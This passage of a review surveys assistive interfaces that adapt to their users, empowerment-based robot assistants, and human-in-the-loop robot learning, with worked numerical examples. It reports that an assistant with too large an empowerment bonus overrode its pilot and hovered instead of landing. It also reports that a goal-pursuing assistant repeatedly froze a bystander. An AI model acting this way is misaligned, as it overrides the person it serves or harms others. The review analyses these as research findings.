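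It is also hard to tell from ordinary use whether a person has adapted. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) makes this point about a study by Madduri and colleagues, in which people moved a cursor with muscle signals while the decoder changed. Madduri and colleagues estimated how strongly each person responded to the cursor and target, and treated changes in the estimate as user adaptation.

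But suppose someone always pushes hard when the cursor is far from the target and disproportionately gently when it is near. A better decoder keeps the cursor near the target more of the time, so the estimated response changes even though the person behaves as before. Waggoner also constructs the reverse case, in which the user changes and the estimate doesn't. He proposes adding small random changes to the decoder so that researchers can separate the user's response from the situations the decoder creates. MIMI's random early interfaces do something similar, but the changes are large and the user feels all of them.

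Rising mutual information is still used as a sign of successful adaptation. *A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces* proposes as a law that information about the user's intention doesn't decrease, on average, as user and machine learn together. The law holds only "under effective learning conditions", so it is close to a definition of effective learning. It also concerns information about the user's intention, which MIMI never measures.

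### Other interfaces that adapt without feedback

A simpler approach bases control on the user's most common movements. In *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface*, De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi (2020) had 20 people without impairments move a cursor with their arms, using eight signals from motion sensors. After 35 seconds of free movement, a program found the two combinations of signals that varied most, called the principal components, and assigned them to the cursor's horizontal and vertical position.

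This mapping stayed the same for 10 participants. For the other 10, the program kept updating it from their latest movements during 18 minutes of practice. Both groups got faster at reaching targets. Those with the adaptive mapping moved less in directions that had no effect on the cursor, and they did no worse when they switched to following a moving target.

Here the interface doesn't need feedback because it treats the largest movements as the intended ones. If a user's largest movement were a tremor, the tremor would control the cursor. De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi also point out that for rehabilitation, the interface would instead have to draw users away from their established movements towards ones they need to recover.

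*A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* (De Santis, 2021) simulated this kind of learning. The simulated user's reward is the share of their movement that reaches the cursor, $\|Bq\|^2/\|q\|^2$, where $q$ is the movement and $B$ the mapping. A movement of 3 units in a direction that controls the cursor and 4 units in one that doesn't gives a reward of 9/25, or 0.36. But a user who moves only along one controlling direction gets the maximum reward of 1, and can then move the cursor only along a line. De Santis had to add a term to prevent such solutions. In MIMI, $\mathcal{H}(x)$ serves a similar purpose by rewarding varied commands.

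The same difficulty appears when information flows from the robot to the person. In *LIMIT* (2023), a robot has information the user lacks, such as where they left their phone, and learns signals that make the user's actions depend on that information. A user who reliably walks away from the phone meets this objective perfectly. *LIMIT* relies on the user to notice the failure and reverse how they read the signals, much as MIMI relies on people to get used to an inverted mouse.

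Christie, Nemlekar and Losey (2024), in *Personalizing Interfaces to Humans with User-Friendly Priors*, try to fix this by adding expectations that most people share. Their example is a light on a self-driving car that is fully on for aggressive driving, half on for defensive driving and off for anything in between. This transmits as much information as a sensible order would, but is hard to guess. They also reward the interface for giving similar messages similar signals and opposite messages opposite signals. In a 15-person study, participants preferred the resulting interfaces and performed better with them.

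An assistive interface could use the same expectations to rule out many scrambled mappings. They wouldn't have helped with the rotated mouse, though, because every rotation maps similar commands to similar movements and opposite commands to opposite movements.

To learn what a command means, and not just that it has a distinct effect, an interface needs some knowledge of what the user might want. *The Open Vault Challenge* (2019) presents a system that users can operate with words in any language, without calibration. The system has a list of possible goals. For each one, it works out what the user's signals would mean if that were the goal. It then picks the goal that makes those meanings most consistent.

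Suppose the user is thinking of one of the digits 1, 2 and 3. The screen highlights 1 and 2, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 3, and each time the user says whether their digit is highlighted, using two made-up words. They answer "ba", "ba", "ku". If the digit is 1, "ba" means yes both times and "ku" means no. If it is 2 or 3, "ba" would have to mean yes once and no once. So the digit is 1, and the system has also learned what the two words mean.

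This fails with only two digits, highlighted one at a time. If a user says "ba" when 1 is highlighted and "ku" when 2 is, they could equally well want 1 and mean yes by "ba", or want 2 and mean no by "ba". A longer list of goals can resolve the ambiguity, but the designer then has to supply that list and know which answer a user would give for each goal.

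## Assistance through empowerment: protecting the user's ability to affect outcomes

MIMI searches for an interface under which the user's commands carry a lot of information. Other researchers take the user's controls as given and train an assistant to change the surroundings so that those controls achieve more. The assistant maximises the user's empowerment, the greatest amount of information the user's actions can carry about what happens later. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the idea in 2005 to motivate an agent that has no task. According to *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), Salge and Polani later proposed keeping a human's empowerment high as part of a substitute for Asimov's laws of robotics.

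### Counting where a person can go

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define the empowerment of a state $s$ over a horizon of $T$ steps as

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_{1:T} \mid s)} \big[\mathcal{H}(s_T \mid s) - \mathcal{H}(s_T \mid a_{1:T}, s)\big]$$

where $s_T$ is the state after the actions $a_1$ to $a_T$. The bracket is the mutual information between the actions and that final state. The maximum covers every way the person might choose their actions, so empowerment measures what they could do, whether or not they do it.

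Suppose a person at a junction in a small grid can stay or move left, right or forward, so they can reach four cells in one step. If they choose each action equally often, the entropy of their next cell is 2 bits. The action fully determines the next cell, so their empowerment is also 2 bits. If boxes block all three exits, every action leaves them where they are, and their empowerment is 0.

| Open exits | Cells within reach | Empowerment |
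|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 3 | 4 | 2 bits |

When each action has only one possible outcome, as here, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells within reach. With one open exit, three of the four actions leave the person in place, so picking actions at random would convey only 0.81 bits. Leaving half of the time gives the maximum of 1 bit.

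If the floor slid the person into one of the four cells at random whatever they did, their empowerment would be 0 even though they could end up in any of them, because their actions wouldn't affect which one.

An assistant with this reward clears the exits without knowing where the person wants to go. It gains the most reward from moving the first box, and the reward is the same whichever exit it opens first.

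The designer has to choose the horizon, much as MIMI's designer has to choose an offset. Suppose the person is in the middle of an empty 7-by-7-cell room, with a door four steps away. In three steps they can reach 25 cells whether or not the door is blocked, so an assistant with a three-step horizon would not increase their empowerment by clearing it. With four steps, the open door adds one cell to the 37 inside the room, which increases their empowerment by 0.04 bits. With a very long horizon, blocking the short route doesn't reduce their empowerment if they can eventually get everywhere by a detour.

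*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent maximising its own empowerment could stay in a fairly small area with many reachable states. An assistant maximising a person's empowerment could presumably keep them in such an area.

### AvE: a bonus for control

Du and colleagues add empowerment to an ordinary reward:

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

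Here $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the human, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets the weight of the bonus. The first term is a task-agnostic reward, such as a penalty for collisions.

In Du and colleagues' gridworld, a simulated person headed straight for a goal, and the assistant could move boxes that were too heavy for the person. To estimate empowerment, the assistant simulated 1,000 random sequences of moves and took the logarithm of the number of different end states. Du and colleagues compared this assistant with one that inferred the goal from the person's movements. They ran 100 trials per condition and excluded failed trials from the average number of steps.

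| Assistant | Success, person boxed into a corner | Steps | Success, person boxed in at the centre | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it with every cell as a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
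| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Cheaper substitute for empowerment | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |

Goal inference was faster, but it often failed when its list of possible goals was wrong or long. When it failed, the assistant put a box on top of the real goal, and the simulated person stood beside it and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence. A real person would probably do something else after a while, so the 50% may be too pessimistic. Du and colleagues suggest switching to empowerment in such cases, because freeing the cell next to the person would also free the goal.

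The last row uses the variance of the simulated end states, because counting states makes no sense when positions are continuous. Variance is fast enough to compute for training with a live user, but it can rank situations differently from empowerment. End positions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give 2 bits of empowerment and a variance of 1.25, while positions of 0 and 10 give only 1 bit and a variance of 25. Du and colleagues acknowledge that variance also counts random motion as control unless the noise is low and about the same everywhere. They compared the variance with the known empowerment of a pendulum, and both were highest with the pendulum upright. They offer no proof that raising either quantity helps a person reach their goal.

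Twenty people then played Lunar Lander with two copilots, one trained with the bonus and one trained without it, using the method of Reddy and colleagues. Both copilots had trained for 500 flights with a simulated pilot, and each participant flew 50 times with each copilot in varying order. Participants succeeded on average in 33% of flights with the bonus and 17% without it ($p < 0.0001$). They also said that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 out of 7). They felt more in control with it (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

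In this study, the empowerment bonus helped a copilot that learns from success and failure, apparently by making the craft steadier, though some of that steadiness left the pilot with less control of the side thrusters. Both copilots also got a reward for landing between the flags, so the study doesn't show that empowerment works on its own.

When Du and colleagues made the empowerment bonus too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. Landing ends the flight and the pilot's influence with it, so an assistant that protects influence can have a reason to prevent landing. In a hypothetical case where landing earns 100 points and hovering gives the pilot 2 bits of empowerment at each of the next 500 steps, hovering is worth more than landing, ignoring discounting, once the bonus's weight $c_{\text{emp}}$ exceeds 0.1. Du and colleagues avoided the problem with a weight of 0.001, but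 they chose it by comparing landing rates, and a designer who doesn't know the task can't make that comparison.

### The influence a person actually uses

Counting every reachable state gives credit for places the person would never go, and simulating enough random futures is slow in a complicated world. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore measure what they call effective empowerment:

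$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathcal{I}(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the behaviour of the human and the assistant (or robot), $a^H_t$ is the human's action, and $s^+$ is the state a random number of steps later. Distant states count for more as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The formula measures how much a person's actual choices affect the future, because it does not take a maximum over possible behaviour.

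Their method, ESR (Empowerment via Successor Representations), trains three networks. One turns the current state and both agents' actions into a list of numbers, the second does the same without the human's action, and the third turns a future state into a list of the same length. The first two learn to match the future that really followed and to reject futures from other moments. The difference between their scores then estimates

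$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}$$

up to a constant, and the assistant gets this difference as its reward. At the junction with one open exit, suppose the person leaves half of the time. Learning that they chose to leave doubles the probability of finding them outside, so the reward is $\log_2 2$, or 1 bit. If a box blocks that exit, the action changes nothing and the reward is 0. Unlike MIMI's score, this reward is available at every step, so ordinary reinforcement learning can use it.

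Measuring actual behaviour has drawbacks for a person who has long lived with a disability. If they have stopped trying to go right because something always blocked the way, the assistant gets no credit for clearing that exit. A strict routine causes a similar problem. Someone who always goes left at the junction is perfectly predictable, so their action there carries 0 bits, the same as if boxes surrounded them. The assistant would gain from clearing their path only if it led to places where their choices are less predictable.

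### When does empowerment imply reward?

Myers and colleagues prove that, for $\gamma$ close enough to 1,

$$\mathcal{E}^{1/2} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

where $\mathcal{J}$ is the average reward the person achieves, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose good actions. High empowerment therefore guarantees some minimum reward. If $\mathcal{E}$ is 1 (in natural units of information) and $\beta$ is 10, the average reward is at least 0.27. With the same empowerment and a $\beta$ of 50, the guarantee falls to 0.05, so it is weaker for more capable people.

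The theorem requires that the person be more likely to choose better actions, following a particular formula. Their possible goals must be spread evenly over all states of the world, so that wanting the cup on the floor is as likely as wanting it on the table. The person and the assistant must also be able to reach every state together. The proof relies on the effect of any one action fading in the long run, so it doesn't cover permanent losses, such as a broken phone.

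The result is also a lower bound on an average, so a particular user may do badly. It doesn't show that the assistant with the highest empowerment gives people the highest reward. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.9$ by default, which gives little weight to anything more than a few dozen steps away.

In the same kind of gridworld as Du and colleagues', ESR learned more slowly than AvE with two boxes but ended up about as good. With more boxes, up to 10, ESR did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then used Overcooked, a cooking game in which the assistant carries ingredients and dishes. A program trained to imitate human players took the person's part. These are the average rewards in three kitchens:

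| Kitchen | ESR | Infers the person's reward | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR did 21% to 40% better than random movement, while neither of the other two methods clearly beat random movement in any kitchen. This is good evidence that the estimator works in larger environments. The comparison with reward inference is less informative, because a method that does far worse than chance may have been poorly implemented or poorly suited to the game.

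In one round, ESR waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to it, although a different pot was nearly full. This follows the person's lead, but somebody who tires easily might prefer the assistant to finish filling the other pot.

People don't always want more options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and so has fewer places to go on holiday. A good assistant shouldn't discourage them. Similarly, shutting a bedroom door at night reduces the number of cells a person can reach, even if they want it shut. Du and colleagues propose combining empowerment with goal inference, and relying on inference when the person's goal is clear, but they leave this to future work.

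### Completing only the predictable part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programs that suggest code as a programmer types. Long suggestions often start well but then include a decision the programmer didn't want. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

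The method takes a finished piece of text, cuts it at a random point, and uses a language model $\hat\pi$ to calculate how predictable the continuation is. The assistant then trains on the longest continuation for which

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{continuation} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta$$

With $\eta = 0.32$, this means a probability above 0.80. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, the first three together have a probability of 0.84 and all four have 0.50, so the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the person.

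The method relates to empowerment because a person's next word can't carry more information about the future than its own entropy, $\mathcal{I} \le \mathcal{H}$. If the word is easy to predict, writing it gives the person little influence, so the assistant may as well write it. The method considers one step at a time and uses ordinary supervised training, not reinforcement learning. It measures influence on the text, so a choice between two equally plausible variable names counts as much as one between two equally plausible algorithms.

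Empower needs no ratings and, in principle, could learn from text people have already written. But in the experiments, language models standing in for the programmer wrote the training solutions to 4,138 problems from a programming contest site. Ellis and colleagues then tested assistants on 554 new problems with a simulated programmer. When Google's Gemma-3-27B played the programmer, a small Llama model trained with Empower led to correct programs on 17.6% of problems. The best alternative, which learned to suggest the next 20 tokens (words or parts of words), reached 7.0%. The results don't include the simulated programmer working alone, so we can't tell how much any of the assistants helps.

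In a double-blind study, 18 people worked on a coding problem with Empower and with an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen of them said they would rather use Empower ($p = 0.015$). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be chance. They accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's. Empower also made fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long.

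Participants later deleted an average of 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion with Empower and 12.9 with the other assistant. As a share of the average suggestion's length, though, deletions were 22% with Empower and 16% with the other assistant, so Empower's text may not have been any more accurate. The study didn't include a trained assistant that stopped at arbitrary points, so it can't separate the benefit of stopping at a decision from the benefit of shorter suggestions.

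This approach could suit someone who types with their eyes and takes several seconds per word. But the language model determines what counts as obvious, and a common phrase may count as obvious even where this person would have written something unusual.

### Other people in the room

People who use assistive robots often live with family or a carer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied what happens to a bystander when an assistant helps only its user. They called it disempowerment when the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

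They proved that the bystander loses out if the assistant often enough takes actions that help the user but harm the bystander. If the assistant takes 10 more such actions than the random assistant, and the bystander loses at least 0.2 bits from each, the loss from them is at least 2 bits. The bystander is worse off overall unless everything else the assistant does makes up for this. The theorem mostly adds up losses it assumes, so experiments are needed to find out how often they happen.

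Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on a 5 by 5 grid, 100 for each set of abilities, and used a three-step horizon. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
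| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

These shares don't measure how large the losses were. An assistant with no systematic effect on bystanders might also leave them slightly worse off in about half the layouts, so the first two rows are hard to interpret, but the 96% is much clearer. The assistant that pursued the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander, perhaps because the bystander's movements got in the way. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do so, because its calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random.

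Empowerment did less harm to bystanders than the alternative here, especially when the assistant was powerful, but it still caused some odd behaviour. One assistant that could only push boxes stayed on the bystander's goal. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user had nothing to gain there.

An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

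Maximizing the sum of people's empowerment can disadvantage a disabled user. Suppose the assistant can either double the user's options from 2 to 4, which adds 1 bit, or clear a room so that the carer's options rise from 16 to 64, which adds 2 bits. It would help the carer, who can do more with the space. Giving the user a larger weight would change this, but somebody has to choose the weights, and the assistant also needs to know what every bystander can do.

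*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises the standard measure for ignoring how to combine several people's power, whether people can attain their goals, and the limits of human reasoning. Its proposed replacement uses a model of how people behave. This could correct some of the problems above, but it again requires the designer to supply a user model.

### The user must already be able to act

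Of the three assumptions, empowerment most relaxes the need for a task distribution. The designer doesn't list goals or write a reward for each one, although the 2024 guarantee assumes that all states are equally likely to be goals. The designer still has to decide what counts as a state. If the state includes the position of every object but not the temperature of the room, the assistant gets no reward for putting the thermostat within the user's reach.

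Empowerment is itself a task-agnostic reward. It is broader than a penalty for tilting a spacecraft, but it still works against some users, such as those who want a door shut or a task finished.

Maximising empowerment also assumes that an interface already exists. In Du and colleagues' study, people pressed keys that already worked, and Myers and colleagues list the need to observe the human's actions as a main limitation of their method. A designer could treat raw gaze signals as the actions and train the interface to maximise empowerment, but this would bring back the problem of the inverted mouse. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* points out that relabelling a mapping leaves its mutual information unchanged. Like the reward for discovering varied skills, empowerment can favour outcomes that nobody wants. An interface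 that could move an arm to any of four empty spots on a table would score 2 bits, while one that could reach only the cup and the phone would score 1 bit.

Du and colleagues describe a person who wants to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person or clear the hallway so the person can walk down it. Du and colleagues' method favours clearing the hallway. But if the person can't walk and has no working control for a wheelchair, clearing the hallway adds no cells they can reach, so the assistant would get no reward for it.

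## Which assumptions working robot systems accept, and what supervision they need

The strongest recent results in human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning come from real robots whose trainers have full use of their hands and have already decided what the robot should do. The trainer's role is mostly to demonstrate the task, correct the robot and put the objects back between attempts, and the robot works alone after training.

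*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, the system that much of the later work builds on or uses for comparison. In one of its tasks, a robot arm has to push a memory card into a slot on a computer motherboard. Slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and too little leaves it partly inserted.

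### Teaching a robot to insert a memory card

The operator first steers the arm with a SpaceMouse, a 3D mouse, and records about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of anything else. This takes about five minutes. A network then learns from camera images to tell the two apart. This success detector supplies the reward, which is 1 when the card is in the slot and 0 otherwise.

The success detector for this task was 97% accurate on test data, but an attempt can last 100 steps. If the detector wrongly reported success on 3% of the steps where the task was unfinished, and these errors were independent, 95% of failed 100-step attempts would contain at least one false success. Real errors probably cluster in certain situations, so it helps that operators can collect extra examples of the situations the detector gets wrong.

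Next, the operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the whole task. The robot then starts practising, making ten decisions per second. When it gets stuck or is about to fail, the operator takes over with the SpaceMouse for a few steps and then hands control back.

The robot learns from all of this with an off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions its current policy didn't choose. The recorded actions can therefore come from the robot, a demonstration or a correction. The algorithm estimates action values much as Reddy and colleagues' copilot did, but it uses the value of the action the current policy would take next instead of the value of the best next action. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher estimated values.

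The algorithm gives human actions extra weight. It keeps demonstrations and corrections in one store and the robot's practice, including the corrections, in another, and draws half of every batch from each. The robot's store for this task reached 32,000 steps. If the human store held 4,000 (an invented number), the algorithm would draw each step in it eight times as often as a step in the robot's store.

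Corrections work best when they are short and specific. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task themselves, because this inflates the value estimates and destabilizes training. A likely reason is that the training data then include successes from positions where the robot alone would have failed.

### What corrections and reinforcement learning each add

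These are some of the results, each from 100 test attempts without help:

| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Clipping a USB cable into place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
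| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |

Across all 12 separately trained skills, the average success rate was 49.7% for imitation and 100% for HIL-SERL. A hundred successes in a row are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, but HIL-SERL's result is still unusually good for real hardware.

For most tasks, the imitation system had as many practice attempts as HIL-SERL and about as many corrections, but it copied the corrections instead of using them for reinforcement learning. The gap therefore comes mostly from the learning method. With ORBIT's simulated user, by contrast, copying successful attempts produced about two thirds of the improvement in success rate. The robot tasks require much more precision, and Luo and colleagues argue that a robot practising on its own learns to recover from small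 errors that the operator never demonstrated. When they forced the grippers open during a task, the robot picked the object up again and continued.

HIL-SERL was also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task against the imitation system's 9.6. Much of this difference is due to the discount factor. At 0.97 per step, a success after 4.8 seconds (HIL-SERL's average for the memory card) is worth 2.9 times as much as one after 8.3 seconds (the imitation system's average). That suits a factory, but discounting, like ORBIT's penalty for each step, rewards speed even when the user would prefer the robot to go slowly.

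Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks tested. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded 48% of the time at inserting the card, never at fitting the dashboard panel, and always at flipping the object. Corrections therefore matter most where the robot has to keep adjusting to what it touches. Luo and colleagues used no corrections for the Jenga task because nobody could usefully intervene while the robot cracked the whip.

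### What HIL-SERL takes for granted

HIL-SERL has no hidden task. The operator and the robot work on one task at a time, so the task distribution contains a single task. The reward is entirely task-specific because the success detector recognises only that task. The finished policy takes no command from a user.

It also needs an excellent existing interface. A SpaceMouse lets a trained operator correct the arm's position and angle within a fraction of a second. Someone who steers with their eyes through ASHA and misses the intended switch on nearly half of first attempts couldn't provide such corrections.

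The 12 skills took 23.75 hours of training, or about two hours each, and an operator had to be ready to step in throughout. At that rate, 50 household skills would take about 100 hours. The starting positions for most tasks varied by only a few centimetres. Luo and colleagues did not test the robot in unstructured surroundings, which they name as a limitation. They see manufacturers who make small batches of many products as the natural users.

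A technician or a carer could still train a robot this way for a disabled person, who would then choose among the finished skills. CASPER already uses a library of ready-made skills. HIL-SERL could make the skills in such a library more reliable, but the person would still need an interface to choose among them.

### Starting from a robot that can already do some of it

HIL-SERL learns each skill almost from scratch. Newer methods often start from a vision-language-action model, the kind of general robot network that Assistron also uses, and improve it by reinforcement learning with human corrections. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists two such methods: ConRFT, which combines imitation with Q-learning, and HAPO, which uses corrections to steer the model away from unwanted movements.

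Starting from a general model reduces the need to learn each task from scratch, but the model must already be partly competent. In *EXPO-FT* (2026), if the model is too weak, researchers first train it on demonstrations until it succeeds about 40% of the time. The operator then corrects it during reinforcement learning. Because the model plans several steps at once, the operator can overwrite some and leave the rest.

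A method called RLT leaves the large model unchanged and trains a smaller network to adjust the model's actions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which uses RLT as a baseline, reports that during training an operator provides corrections and decides when the robot should switch between the large model and the smaller network. In the phone-charging task, the smaller network could adjust only the right arm, so the designers had already worked out which part of the movement needed improvement.

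*BEE* (2026) weakens a different assumption, that the operator's corrections are the right actions to copy. It predicts how a person would correct the model's proposed action and how consistent that correction would be in each direction. Suppose an operator moves the gripper left by 4, 5, 5 and 6 millimetres on four attempts, but vertically by −3, 0, 2 and 5. BEE treats the leftward correction as a reliable guide and gives the robot more freedom to find its own vertical movement. On three real tasks and one simulated task, BEE succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% for RLT with the same amount of robot practice.

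This could help a teacher with a tremor, whose corrections would vary around the intended movement. It would help less with a teacher who always pulled to the right because they couldn't reach left, since that consistent error would look reliable.

Even trained operators give poor corrections on humanoid robots, because so many joints have to move together. *ROVE* (2026) therefore learns a value function from recordings of mixed quality and uses it to evaluate human corrections, much as ORBIT grades the actions in its recordings. ROVE outperformed other methods that learn from experience and kept improving over several rounds of practice and correction.

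*Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (2025) turns physical corrections into words. For example, a nudge to the left might become an instruction to move left. The paper reports 100% success on several tasks within 101 minutes of training. Spoken corrections would suit some people who can't use a SpaceMouse, but the system learns to link words to movements from operators who can.

Most of this work has kept HIL-SERL's basic supervision. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, which was tested on five tasks, starts from 20 successful demonstrations and then uses human corrections made with a SpaceMouse.

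### One operator, several robots

Other researchers try to reduce the hours of supervision. In *Genie Centurion* (2025), one person supervises several robots. A program predicts whether each robot will succeed and alerts the person when one needs help. That robot then goes back to an earlier point, and the person shows it a better way to continue.

In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised 12 robots. One corrected the robots remotely, while the other watched them, decided when they needed help and put objects back in place. Each hour of robot practice therefore took 10 minutes of human time, compared with an hour for HIL-SERL's single operator. The robots succeeded on 80% to 95% of attempts at four tasks and completed 1.7 to 4.2 times as many tasks in a given time as the original model.

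This saving requires many robots in one place. A disabled person with one robot at home can't spread a supervisor's time over 12 machines. A company could offer remote corrections to many homes, but someone in each home would still have to pick up what the robot dropped.

Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that constant human supervision limits training because people get tired, react late and cost money. They describe their system, AutoSERL, as providing the benefits of human corrections without a person in the loop.

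### Rewards from a written goal

HIL-SERL needs a new success detector for every task. A general reward model could replace these detectors by evaluating any task from a written description. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents one called VLAC. Given two camera images from an attempt and a written goal, it estimates how much progress the robot made between them and whether it has finished. The robot therefore gets feedback throughout the attempt, not only at the end.

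On four real tasks, VLAC's general reward replaced the task-specific detector, and training with it raised success from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. Adding human guidance made learning 50% more sample-efficient and raised final success to as much as 100%.

Replacing the detector saves little human time, because collecting examples for HIL-SERL's detector took about five minutes, while the supervised practice took hours. The larger benefit is that a robot could start on a new task without a technician, provided the reward model scores that task correctly.

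*RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 models as judges of real robot recordings. The most accurate was a relatively small model the researchers had trained for this. Better accuracy on recordings also led to better reinforcement learning. But the leading general-purpose models were unreliable on some robots and scenes, and even small reward errors could affect how well the robot learned. The paper leaves judging long, multi-stage tasks to future work.

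The main unknown for an assistive interface is what the user wants, and a general reward model doesn't supply it. VLAC can evaluate whether a robot has put the cup on the table, but it has to be given that task in words. If a program guesses the task from the user's gaze and guesses wrong, VLAC rewards the robot at every step for progress towards something the user didn't want.

### A brain-computer interface with a copilot

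*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) describes an assistive system in which the user stays in control after training. The system recorded brain activity through an electroencephalography (EEG) cap, which requires no surgery. EEG signals are much noisier than those from implants, so a copilot helped people steer a cursor and a robot arm.

One of the four participants was paralysed in the legs by a complete spinal cord injury at chest level. People with such an injury usually keep the use of their arms, so he wasn't among those who most need to control a computer by brain activity.

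The decoder had to distinguish four actions. The paralysed participant tried to move his left leg, right leg or both legs, or kept still, to move the cursor left, right, up or down respectively. People look where they want the cursor to go, and eye movements affect EEG recordings, so a decoder could seem to detect movement intentions while actually tracking the eyes. To prevent this, the researchers put the instruction "left leg" at random places on the screen during training, which made gaze useless for predicting the action.

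In the cursor task, participants had to reach one of eight targets around a circle and stay on it for half a second, then return to the centre. The copilot was given all nine positions in advance but not which one the participant wanted. It estimated a probability for each from the cursor's path and the decoded movements, and pulled the cursor towards each target in proportion to its probability.

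The copilot learned this by reinforcement learning, without human participants, in 1.2 million simulated steps with artificial decoder signals. Its reward was positive for movement towards the correct target and negative for movement away from it. Like ASHA's robot, it practised with a known list of goals and a reward for each. The artificial signals also served as a user model, so the study brought back two of the requirements that human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning was meant to remove.

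With the copilot, the paralysed participant reached 3.9 times as many targets per minute and the others 2.1 times as many, according to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review that cites the published study. The earlier preprint by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, gives 4.3 and 2.3. In the preprint, participants took about as long to first touch the target as they did without the copilot, but the median time they then needed to settle on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. Knowing the exact target positions helps most at this stage. If someone wanted to stop between two targets, the copilot's pull towards targets would hinder them. Lee and colleagues say that for tasks without fixed goals, such as drawing, the system becomes an ordinary brain-computer interface. To make that switch, something would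 have to recognise that the user had started to draw.

The robot arm's copilot used a fixed rule instead of reinforcement learning. A camera system found four blocks and four crosses on a table. The arm picked up a block when the participant steered it within 2.54 centimetres of the block, and put the block down when steered near a cross. Participants no longer had to hold the arm steady to signal a grasp.

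In a test with one named block and one named cross, the paralysed participant succeeded on 0 of 32 attempts without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it. Picking a block and a cross at random would succeed about twice in 32 attempts, so his steering clearly mattered, but he still failed more than two thirds of the time. The other three participants succeeded on 25 of 80 attempts without the copilot and 63 of 80 with it. In a longer task with four blocks, where participants could correct their mistakes, he left 93% of the blocks in the right place and took a median of about six and a half minutes.

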